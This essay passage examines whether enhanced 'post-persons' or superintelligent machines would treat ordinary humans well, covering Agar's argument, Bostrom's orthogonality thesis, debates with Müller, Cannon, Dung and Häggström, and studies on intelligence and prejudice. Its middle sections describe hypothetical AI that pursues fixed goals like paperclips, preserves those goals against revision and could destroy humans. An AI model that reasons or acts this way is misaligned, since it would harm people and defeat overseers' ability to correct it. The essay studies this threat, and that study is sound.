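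Agar is more worried about supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone secures a great benefit. These are much more common. We can nearly always learn something useful from an experiment, and researchers use monkeys because they resemble us enough to be good models of human disease. If post-persons developed from humans and had diseases of their own, Agar says, we would be ideal subjects. They would probably also find uses for us that we can't imagine, just as humans have found uses for many things that apes ignore. He mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will eventually turn all the matter in the universe into a medium for thought, which might include our brains.

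Agar doesn't expect us to share much in the benefits. Rhesus monkeys have helped researchers study Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for an expensive treatment. Even someone who thought it wrong to harm sheep for human benefit wouldn't use new building techniques to make stimulating homes for sheep while people were badly housed. He thinks a lower status does more to protect a being from harm than to get it a share of the benefits. We could hope for a share only if post-persons produced enough to meet everyone's needs at once.

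### Why persons may not be sacrificed for benefits

At present, nobody may sacrifice a person, even for a very great benefit. Ethics committees would forbid a lethal experiment on an unwilling patient no matter how much doctors might learn from it. Agar considers two explanations for this prohibition.

Persons may be protected because of something about themselves, such as their capacity for practical reason. We would still have that capacity after post-persons arrived, so we would keep the protection. Alternatively, persons may be protected because they have the highest status of all the beings involved. In that case, we could lose our protection simply because post-persons existed, even if we had not changed.

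Agar's conclusion depends on the second explanation. If the first is right, post-persons might rank above us and take the last places in the lifeboat, but they could not permissibly experiment on us for their own benefit. Since he assumes they would treat us exactly as we deserve, they would not experiment on us, and the main danger he describes would disappear.

Agar supports the second explanation with two examples. We think it acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits, and to carry out painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for serious human diseases. In both cases, a gap in status seems to make it permissible to sacrifice the lower being to benefit the higher one. Agar infers that the gap between post-persons and us would make it permissible to sacrifice us for their benefit.

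But carrots and monkeys also lack the capacity for practical reason that persons have, so the examples fit the first explanation just as well. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a being that clearly had this capacity but ranked below someone else, and the only such beings would be ourselves, living alongside post-persons. The carrots are particularly weak evidence because eating a carrot never wrongs it, so the rabbit's higher status doesn't explain why the carrot may be eaten.

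A better test is how we treat animals when no higher being stands to benefit. To test a vaccine for dogs, researchers may deliberately infect some unvaccinated dogs. The dogs that benefit have the same status as those that fall ill, so if persons were protected because they are the highest-ranked beings involved, these dogs should be protected too. Yet most people who accept animal research would allow this experiment and would be horrified by the same experiment on unwilling humans. Presumably they object because of something about humans themselves, which supports the first explanation.

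Agar could say that dog owners benefit too, or that human researchers are involved. But we can imagine a wildlife vet who kills one wild monkey to learn how to relieve a painful disease in a thousand others that no human will ever meet. Killing the monkey still seems easier to justify than killing a person to relieve the same disease in a thousand people.

Douglas suggested to Agar that if the difference in status were small, it might matter only in emergencies. Agar answers that the known gaps in status are large and affect much more than emergencies. He returns to the language school, where intermediate lessons differ greatly from introductory ones even though the best introductory student knows almost as much as the worst intermediate one. This gives some reason to expect that any gap between enhanced beings and us would be large. But even with a large gap, we might keep a right not to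 be used for other beings' benefit, just as a school with a very demanding advanced class may still forbid teachers to hit students in any class.

### Whether we may treat animals this way

The examples also work only if our treatment of animals is permissible. If that treatment is wrong, it can't justify treating us the same way, and post-persons who gave us everything we deserved would not treat us that way.

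McMahan thinks much of how people treat animals is wrong. He points out that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year, most of them after long periods of suffering, for what he considers a trivial difference in pleasure between meals with meat and meals without it. He also argues that people's beliefs about animals are inconsistent with their beliefs about humans whose cognitive capacities are, and always will be, no higher than a chimpanzee's. Most people would approve of killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody would suggest killing one of these humans, even to save several others.

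This common belief is a problem for Agar. If these humans have a lower status than other people but nobody may sacrifice them, a gap in status doesn't always permit sacrifice. If they have full status despite their limited capacities, status doesn't depend only on cognitive capacity, and we have less reason to expect a gain in capacity to raise it. Agar could reply that the common belief is mistaken, but few people would agree.

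Agar doesn't need all our uses of animals to be permissible, however. Suppose someone gives up meat and leather but still thinks that researchers may kill a few monkeys to cure a terrible human disease. She accepts that a being may sometimes be sacrificed to benefit another of higher status. She can still resist Agar's conclusion by saying that monkeys lack the capacities that protect people, but then she has to explain why only those capacities matter. Someone who objects even to those experiments doesn't have to explain this. So the more comfortable people are with how we treat animals, the more Agar's argument should worry them.

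### Whether the harm could be worth it

Several critics accept that post-persons might outrank us but deny that it would be wrong to create them. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response to worries about higher status fails. But Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, rejects Agar's claim that we would end up worse off. Rhesus monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated monkeys only in morally justified ways. If morality required humans to make up for any harm they did to monkeys, the monkeys might lose nothing overall, and we might likewise lose nothing in a world of just post-persons.

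This is a good reply, because Agar bases his pessimism about compensation on how humans behave but assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly. Compensation might be possible even for the risk of a lethal experiment. If post-persons cured most cancers and sacrificed one person in a million each year, almost everyone would have a better chance of a long life than before. But the person sacrificed would still lose their life, and many of us think it is wrong to kill one person for the sake of the rest.

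Douglas adds that even uncompensated harms might be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer of a world with all of today's sentient animals but no persons. Creating persons would make the animals worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. He thinks it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong, and the same may be true of creating post-persons. If existing humans became post-persons, they might benefit too, since they would be harder to sacrifice.

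We, however, would be in the position of the animals, which had no say in the decision, rather than that of the godlike observer. Even if it is permissible for an impartial outsider to create beings whose lives are worth more than the harm they do, those who would suffer the harm may still be entitled to refuse.

In *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013), Persson objects that Agar considers only the costs to us. Even if creating post-persons would be bad for mere persons, it might not be bad overall, because the benefits to post-persons might outweigh our losses. By contrast, *The perils of post-persons* (2013) praises Agar's conclusion and expresses wonder that some scientists and philosophers are willing to contemplate their own obsolescence.

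Persson is right that badness for us isn't the same as badness overall, but Agar has a reason for giving our losses priority. He describes post-persons as especially needy, and points out that if we don't create them, they will have no unmet needs. If we do create them and they sacrifice us, we are harmed. Many people think similarly about having children. A couple who decide against it don't wrong the child they might have had, however happy it would have been, but they would wrong a neighbour if they harmed her to improve their child's life. Anyone who thinks we have equally strong reasons to create good lives and to avoid harming existing people will side with Persson.

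Persson's objection offers no reassurance about how superior beings would treat us, because it would justify creating them even if they made our lives much worse. The same is true of Douglas's suggestion that the harms could be outweighed, though not of his suggestion that they could be compensated.

Crutchfield points out that post-persons might not do everything they were permitted to do, and Rakić expects them to sacrifice us only rarely. This is reassuring if they would be giving up a benefit to themselves, but less so if the benefit is a cure for someone else. A doctor who is permitted to use monkeys to save a dying child can't easily refuse out of kindness to monkeys, and a post-person with sick patients of her own kind might feel equally bound to use us.

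Gray argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than us, because status depends on vulnerability and they would be less vulnerable. They would be able to control their own mental states, including pain, perhaps through implants that control genetically altered brain cells with light. It is hard to believe that a woman would matter less if she learned to switch off her pain, since killing her would still take away the rest of her life. Mice are also more vulnerable than we are in most respects, but few people conclude that they have a higher status. Vulnerability may give us a stronger claim to help in many situations without giving us a higher status.

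In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2022) argues that even philosophers who share Buchanan's view should accept that post-persons would rank above us. He reasons that if full status is the highest there is and post-persons outrank us, then they have full status and we have only partial status. But he defines post-persons as having a higher status than ours, and Buchanan would deny that any enhanced person fits that definition.

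Terrill also suggests that the prospect of losing our immunity may be a reason to strengthen current protections for beings of lower status. Stronger protections would help animals immediately. They are less certain to help us, because post-persons who always did what was right would not be bound by our rules if those rules gave us more than we deserved. They could still help us if post-persons learned some of their morality from us, or if morality has always required better protection for animals.

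## The case that reasoning ability leaves an agent's ends open

Agar assumes that post-persons would care about morality, so he thinks they would harm us only when morality permitted it. But defenders of the orthogonality thesis think a being could reason far better than we do and still have no interest in doing what is right.

The idea goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. It tells people what is true and how to get what they want, but what they want comes from their passions (Hume's word for desires and emotions of every kind). He thought a man could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without making any mistake in reasoning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Hume's remark that reason is the slave of passion, and concludes that good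 goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter.

Hume accepted that reason can influence desires. A woman who wants to drink what she thinks is water will stop wanting it when she learns that it is bleach. Similarly, the surgeons who operated on babies without anaesthetic had only misjudged the facts, so Harris's best cases fit Hume's view. Hume would deny only that an argument could have made a surgeon care about babies if he didn't already. He would also ask why somebody who didn't care about justifying himself to others would ever step onto Singer's escalator.

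Many philosophers reject Hume's claim. Immanuel Kant, for one, thought that reason can determine what we must do and also move us to do it.

### Educated perpetrators and the scientists who left

Both sides have found examples in Nazi Germany. In January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa on Berlin's Lake Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Many held doctorates, mostly in law. German doctors joined the Nazi party at a much higher rate than the general population, and Josef Mengele, who experimented on children at Auschwitz, had doctorates in anthropology and medicine.

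Harris could say that these men held absurd beliefs about race, which clearer thinking would have corrected. That may be true of some, but it is harder to believe of the doctors who killed disabled patients in the regime's "euthanasia" programme, since they must have known that their patients could suffer.

On the other side, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. The philosopher Leonard Dung reports this as a reason to think that intelligence brings moral insight, in an online summary of his 2024 article *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* He adds that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, and names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

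But many of the scientists who left were Jewish, and the regime had driven them out of their posts. Albert Einstein didn't need unusual moral insight to see what was wrong with a movement that wanted to force him out. Leading scientists also had colleagues abroad who could find them work, which a provincial judge did not. Heisenberg stayed and did nuclear research for the regime, but he never joined the party. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are stronger exceptions. Both had won the Nobel Prize in physics, supported Hitler before he came to power, and campaigned against what they called Jewish physics.

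We can't learn much about intelligence in general from the perpetrators' doctorates either. Modern states fill their ministries with lawyers, so any meeting of senior officials will include many lawyers, whatever its purpose. The German resistance also included lawyers and theologians. To learn whether ability tends to make people better or worse, we would have to compare people who differ in ability and little else, as the studies in the next section try to do. But the perpetrators do show that one person can combine good planning with terrible aims, and one clear case is enough for Hume's argument.

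### Bostrom's version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a similar claim about artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine with any amount of this skill might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. If a machine with the second goal used people as material for paperclips, it would do so without malice.

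The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom thinks Hume's theory supports the thesis but isn't necessary for it. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs.

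Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers prefer. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still be brilliant at planning, such as scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. He thinks an agent might likewise lack whatever ability it takes to appreciate moral facts and still be superb at everything else.

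Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence suits the question of how the strong will treat the weak, because skill at planning is what gives a being power over others. One could object that his result depends on this definition, and Carter and Gordon would say that a mind with no practical wisdom isn't flourishing, however well it plans. But such a mind could still have power over weaker beings, as a farmer has power over his hens whether or not he is wise.

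### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

Intelligence might still lead to kindness indirectly. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways this could happen. They argue that in a highly intelligent AI system, each is either insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design.

The simplest reason to be kind is that kindness benefits the agent, as it often does among equals who can retaliate. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), an online encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to edit, benevolence towards humans is useful to an AI system only while the two are roughly equal in power. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the writer Lincoln Cannon reports that Fox used people's treatment of horses to illustrate the point in a talk. A farmer had good reason to look after the horse that pulled his plough until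 he bought a tractor.

Lincoln Cannon objects that the animal rights movement is becoming more influential. It is, but people join it because they care about animals, so its growing influence isn't evidence that caring about animals benefits the people who do it. It does suggest that weak beings are better off when some of the strong are willing to argue on their behalf with the rest.

A being might also make itself permanently benevolent so that others would trust it. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal, and lets potential partners verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. This would protect us only if we could read the being's motives and had something it wanted but couldn't take. Even then, it might become honest rather than kind, which wouldn't help anyone it had no agreement with.

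The third is that a being would come to value our welfare for its own sake. Children who share their toys to please their parents often end up caring about the other children. The LessWrong entry compares this to a moral shift that Kant described. It calls such a shift unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI system, because changing its goals usually makes an agent less likely to achieve its original ones. For example, a miser who knew a novel would make him generous would have a good reason not to read it.

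This last argument is stronger for machines than for people. Few misers choose their reading so carefully, and Bostrom himself says that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. If post-persons were enhanced humans, they might be just as happy to let their goals drift, which could lead them to care about us more or less.

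### Whether moral and general learning come together

If an agent can't become very intelligent without also becoming morally perceptive, the dangerous combination of high intelligence and moral insensitivity might hardly ever arise. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation. A baby depends on the people around her, so she has to learn to predict them. To predict them well, she must represent their wants and beliefs separately from her own. She also watches how people deal with one another to work out whom to imitate. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. If general intelligence grows out of the same kind of learning, it may be hard to remove a being's ethical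 sensitivity without damaging the rest of its mind.

Railton cites research showing that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention and self-control, and are bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others, though films tend to portray them as coldly brilliant. He admits that "Machiavellian" people, who exploit others for their own advantage, can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time, but he points out that they live off communities they could not have built. No known human society consists mostly of people who play trust games in the purely self-interested way economists call rational, and he says people in the most effective communities are the furthest from playing this way.

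This is a good reason to expect intelligent beings to cooperate with one another, but it leaves open how they would treat outsiders. The citizens of ancient Athens built one of the most productive intellectual communities in history, and they owned slaves. Post-persons might share their discoveries freely and keep their promises to each other, yet still use us in experiments. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that evolved intelligence is never independent of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A cat's intelligence involves values in this sense, but they don't stop it from killing mice.

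The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argue that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two ways. When these people say that machines will escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. When they say that intelligence can serve any goal, they mean the narrower ability to pursue a goal that is already fixed. Müller and Cannon accept both claims on these readings, but deny that they can be combined. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them as a result. Someone who had grown up wanting only to make paperclips could think it over and stop. A being with more general intelligence than us ought to be at least as good at questioning its goals.

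Dung replies that both objections confuse moral understanding with moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants, so it is compatible with a superintelligence that writes the best ethics papers. If all it wants is paperclips, it can conclude that it ought to stop making them and still continue. It can also reconsider its goal, but it has no motive to change it, since wanting something else would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

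This answers Müller and Cannon better than it answers Railton. Railton uses "sensitivity to ethical concerns" to mean an ability both to detect ethically relevant features and to respond to them appropriately, so his definition already includes conduct. Dung needs to show that a being could learn to detect these features without learning to respond appropriately. The Machiavellians Railton describes suggest that at least some individuals can. Railton claims only that ethical responsiveness could turn out to be a deep feature of superintelligent systems, not that every such system would be moral. Dung notes that this claim is strictly compatible with Bostrom's thesis.

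Dung has more difficulty with the fact that people do revise their goals, and he offers two replies. One is to count only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as a human's final goals, since people can't reason their way out of these. But hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause. They still felt hungry, so perhaps their final goal never changed, but they no longer acted on it, and a powerful being's actions are what matter to the weak. His other reply is that machines may differ from us, so that intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI "but not in humans". That is a reasonable position for a philosopher of AI, but it means his defence may not apply to enhanced humans, who are the post-persons most writers on moral enhancement have in mind.

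The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, takes a stronger position. Müller and Cannon had imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go, and asked why it could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that it could certainly consider the second idea. But for an agent that values only winning, "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", so it would reject the idea as false, just as it would the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Humans, he suggests, revise their goals because they are confused about what they want. The closest human equivalent he can think of to the machine's single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

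The addict is an odd example, because many addicts hate their craving and many eventually quit. Häggström would presumably say that an addict who quits never wanted only heroin. He gave a similar answer when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize a better goal and adopt it. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been more complicated all along, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier project. He later conceded that this is somewhat circular. With enough ingenuity, one can redescribe any change of heart as the discovery of an older desire. A man who gives up meat after reading Singer may have acquired a new concern for animals, or he may have noticed that he had always had one. If the second description is right, the book would have had no effect on a reader who lacked that concern.

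### Whether moral knowledge would compel good conduct

Dung's reply depends on a gap between knowing what is right and wanting to do it. Some philosophers think there is no such gap. Häggström raised this possibility in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), and in his later paper he calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires three disputed claims:

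1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Whoever knows them is bound to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what morality requires and do it. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but thinks nobody can rule it out.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65.35% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 25.88% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. They were almost evenly divided on internalism, with 41.18% for it and 44.80% for externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motive to do it. The survey had no question on whether we can know moral truths, but Dung says few philosophers now deny that we can. If opinions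 on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would accept both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. They think a moral judgement motivates someone only if they are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and that even then other motives can outweigh it, as they did for Rakić on his bus. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and even if it were, its desire to make paperclips might outweigh its moral motivation.

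Dung nevertheless grants the strongest version, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that it doesn't help. He considers the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory extremely well and doesn't care about it at all. An example would be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice, knows exactly which acts other people call wrong, and commits them whenever it suits him. Strong internalists usually accept that such a man could exist, but deny that he makes genuine moral judgements. They think that when he says cruelty is wrong, he is either repeating other people's word for it or doesn't fully grasp the concept.

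So internalism limits what we may call a moral judgement but does not predict how anyone will behave. Similarly, defining a vegetarian as someone who avoids meat doesn't stop anyone from eating it. If a superintelligence told us that killing was wrong and then killed us, internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

A being that can outplan us in every practical matter but has no genuine moral knowledge would give us the same reasons to fear it whether or not we called it a superintelligence. A defender of the argument could reply that it isn't one, since it lacks some knowledge that we have. That may be right, but by the same standard the professor isn't fully intelligent either, which makes him no less dangerous. We would simply need another name for such beings.

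We also don't know whether objective morality would favor our survival. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would follow if the true morality required us to maximize pleasure. A being that knew this and acted on it might convert all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would destroy them. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we might keep the Milky Way and give up the other galaxies. If the three claims are true, the result is close to Agar's problem, in which a superior being sacrifices us because it is good.

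### How likely the bad combinations are

Dung's replies mostly succeed in defending the claim that a very intelligent being could have terrible goals, but they don't show that it probably would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that almost all combinations of high intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that they are all about equally likely. People who accept the first claim can easily start assuming the second. For example, a skilled vet could hate animals, but very few do, because people who hate animals rarely spend years learning to treat them.

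Bostrom claims only that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, and he says in a footnote that this doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal we like. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong thesis, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any given environment, from a weak one, that for almost any pairing there is some environment where it can exist. The strong thesis has counterexamples. In one of Häggström's, a more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds. It offers to preserve a heap of paperclips the size of Sweden's highest mountain if the maximizer rewrites its own goal. The maximizer agrees because that way there will be more paperclips.

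There may be possibilities between Bostrom's view and Häggström's Tall Order. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of an agent's goals as following a path while it reflects on them. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a limited number of places where it could end, some of them much better for us than others. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, raises another possibility, that a superintelligence would adopt several conflicting goals and be unable to act at all. We might survive that fairly well, unless we had come to depend on it.

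The likelihood of a bad outcome therefore depends on where a being's goals come from. A machine's goals depend partly on its training, while enhanced humans would start with human goals. Bostrom similarly suggests that digital copies of human minds might keep some of the original person's motives even after becoming superintelligent, although he warns that copying or enhancing these minds could corrupt those motives. There is little reason to expect someone who took a drug that doubled her intelligence to adopt a goal as alien as making paperclips. She would presumably still love her children and feel sorry for an injured dog the next morning, but she would probably also still want cheap eggs, even if hens suffered to produce them.

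## Whether more able people are less biased against the weak

People already differ a good deal in how well they reason, even though no drug can yet double anyone's intelligence. If Harris is right that better reasoning corrects moral bias, more able people should be at least somewhat kinder than others to animals and disadvantaged humans. Psychologists have looked for this difference in several large samples, but mostly they could only compare people without changing their ability. More able people also tend to have richer parents, more schooling and different friends, so it is hard to tell whether ability itself explains any difference in kindness.

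### Clever children and meat

Gale, Deary and colleagues (2007), in *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood*, used data from a study that has followed people born in Great Britain in one week of April 1970. They looked at 8,170 people who took an intelligence test at age ten and told an interviewer at thirty whether they were vegetarian. Of these, 366 (4.5%) said they were, though a third of the 366 also said they ate fish or chicken. The vegetarians had scored about five IQ points higher as children than the others.

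Gale and colleagues found that the odds of being vegetarian were 38% higher for every extra 15 points of childhood IQ. But the vegetarians also had better qualifications and higher-status jobs, and three quarters of them were women. After allowing for sex, social class and qualifications, the increase was 20%. That may be too low, because intelligence helps people get qualifications, so adjusting for qualifications removes some of its effect. At 20%, an extra 15 points would raise someone's chance of being vegetarian from about 4.5% to 5.4%.

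Diet probably didn't cause the higher scores, since most of the vegetarians seem to have given up meat some years after the test. It is less clear that they did it for the animals. Gale and colleagues suggest that clever people may think a vegetarian diet is healthier, or may just have different tastes in food, as they do in newspapers. But the vegetarians were nearly twice as likely as other people to work in education and somewhat more likely to want the government to redistribute income. Many of them may therefore have had moral reasons. The vegans, who had given up the most for animals, had an average childhood IQ of only 95, but there were just nine of them.

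Even if every vegetarian in the study avoided meat out of concern for animals, most clever people did not. On the higher of the two estimates of vegetarianism, more than nine in ten people with an IQ of 130 would have eaten meat.

### Thinking harder about species

Caviola, Everett and Faber's speciesism questionnaire measures bias against animals more directly than diet does. In a summary for the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, Caviola reports that education made no difference, but people with more empathy were less speciesist. So were people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for evidence against one's own opinions and being willing to change them.

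Years of schooling are only a rough guide to reasoning ability, but if ability reduced speciesism much, educated people would probably be at least slightly less speciesist. Open-mindedness looks more promising for Harris, but it is more a habit than an ability, and many clever people never question what they eat. It may also not be what reduces speciesism. Speciesists tend to think that strong groups should dominate weak ones, and that belief could make people both less open-minded and less concerned about animals.

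An experiment can avoid this problem by changing how people think. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, asked some of their 3,288 participants to think emotionally and others deliberatively. Deliberation made people less inclined to favour dogs over other animals, but more inclined to favour humans over animals. Caviola and Capraro suggest this is because people like animals, especially dogs, but on reflection give humans a higher moral status and rank dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs about equally.

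Careful thought corrected a bias, as Harris would expect, since caring more about dogs than about pigs is hard to justify. But it also widened the gap between people's concern for humans and their concern for animals. Asking people to deliberate may just prompt them to give the answer they think a rational person would give, and a few minutes in an experiment is little time to follow Singer's argument to its conclusion. Still, the result is a difficulty for the view that sympathy holds back moral progress.

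In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) gave children and adults in the United States and Spain dilemmas that required choosing between humans and monkeys with differing cognitive capacities. Children were again less likely than adults to put humans first. Both age groups also tended to favour the individuals with higher cognitive capacity, regardless of species, though children did so less consistently.

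This suggests that adults rank humans above animals partly on the principle that cleverer beings matter more. That principle favours us as long as we are the cleverest beings. If enhanced beings kept it, they would rank themselves above us without being speciesist.

### Prejudice against other people

Among humans, more able people tend to be less prejudiced against others, but the tendency is weak. Across 23 studies with 27,011 participants, the average correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice is −0.19. If you picked two people at random, the more able one would be the less prejudiced about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

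In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri (2012) analyzed data on 15,874 people in two British samples, one of them from the 1970 cohort that Gale's team studied. Children with lower intelligence scores grew up to be more racist on average, even after the researchers controlled for education and socioeconomic status. Conservative ideology statistically accounted for most of the link. This might mean that less able people find conservative views more appealing and pick up racism along with them. But people who already dislike other races might also be drawn to such views, and researchers can't easily distinguish the two explanations with a statistical model of survey answers.

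These studies mostly covered groups that liberals tend to sympathize with. *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) covered a wider range of groups, using a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. Brandt and Crawford measured ability with a ten-item vocabulary test and prejudice with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rated each group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that the vocabulary test correlates well with other tests of ability but isn't a perfect or complete measure.

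People with lower scores were colder towards groups seen as liberal or unconventional and towards groups whose members have little choice about belonging, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were colder towards groups seen as conservative and freely chosen. Pacific Standard's *Trump Supporters Are Prejudiced—and So Are You* lists these groups as Christian fundamentalists, big business, Christians in general, the Tea Party and the military. Low and high scorers showed about the same total amount of bias. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *Intelligence and Prejudice*, takes this to refute the popular view that intelligent people are less prejudiced.

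The finding may refute that view, but it is less worrying for the weak than it seems. Brandt and Crawford count any negative evaluation of a group as prejudice, even if there is a good reason for it. That includes disliking big business because of how it treats its workers, which a person may have thought about carefully. Big business and the military are also not weak groups. Other research has also found that more able people have warmer attitudes towards low-status groups and colder ones towards high-status groups. If superior beings had the same tendency, they would feel warmer towards us, since we would presumably be a low-status group.

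However, it is easy to say that one feels warmly about a group, and more able people may be better at guessing which answers will make a good impression. The sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke (2016) compared white Americans with higher and lower scores on a vocabulary test. Those with higher scores were less likely to express prejudice against black people and more likely to support racial equality in principle, but no more likely to support various policies intended to bring it about. A minority would probably prefer support for such policies to expressions of goodwill.

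### Reasoning in one's own favour

Harris's argument depends on more able people being better at noticing when they are wrong. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) review research on whether they are. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours what one already believes.

In one study, American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% said the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4% said Germany should ban it. Students who scored above the group's average on intelligence were as biased as the rest. In another study, the same researchers found a myside bias on 15 policy questions, and it was no smaller among the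 more able students on any of them.

The participants in these studies were all university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, so any effect of ability is harder to detect. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne (2021) points out that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, score higher on tests of rational thinking in general. Stanovich and colleagues agree that ability helps with some of these tests. More able people are better at judging an argument only by its logic when researchers tell them to set their opinions aside, but without that instruction they are often just as biased as anyone else.

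This matters a great deal for the weak because in ordinary life somebody has to point out that a bias may be at work, and hens can't do that. We could at least tell post-persons when we thought they were biased. If they resembled abler humans, they might then be very good at setting their prejudices aside, but they would have to be willing to listen.

Ability might even make bias worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results that was easy to misread. Some participants read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it showed whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Participants who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it supported their politics than when it contradicted them. Among participants who were bad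 with numbers, the difference was 25 points. Kahan's team concluded that people use their ability selectively to protect the beliefs they value, and called this motivated numeracy.

The effect would be a serious problem for Harris, but it may not be real. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported failing to replicate it while testing a way to reduce bias. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by a team led by Emil Persson (not the philosopher Ingmar Persson), was a better test. The team published its plan in advance and had a sample large enough to detect the effect, but didn't find it.

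Connor, Sullivan and colleagues observe in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that most of this research has also concerned American arguments about gun control. Thérèse Lind and colleagues (2018) instead asked 1,015 Swedish adults to interpret figures on refugees and crime. People on both sides of the immigration debate tended to misread the figures in favour of their own side, but those who were better with numbers did so less. Refugees are a better example of a weak group than gun owners are, so on balance this evidence slightly favours Harris. In many situations ability doesn't seem to make people less biased, but there is little reason to think that it makes them more so.

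### Cooperation with people who can hit back

The most impressive evidence that intelligence makes people behave better comes from economics. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), students took an intelligence test and, two days later, played games for money with others who had similar scores. Nobody told them how the groups had been chosen, and hardly anyone guessed. The experiment had 792 participants in all.

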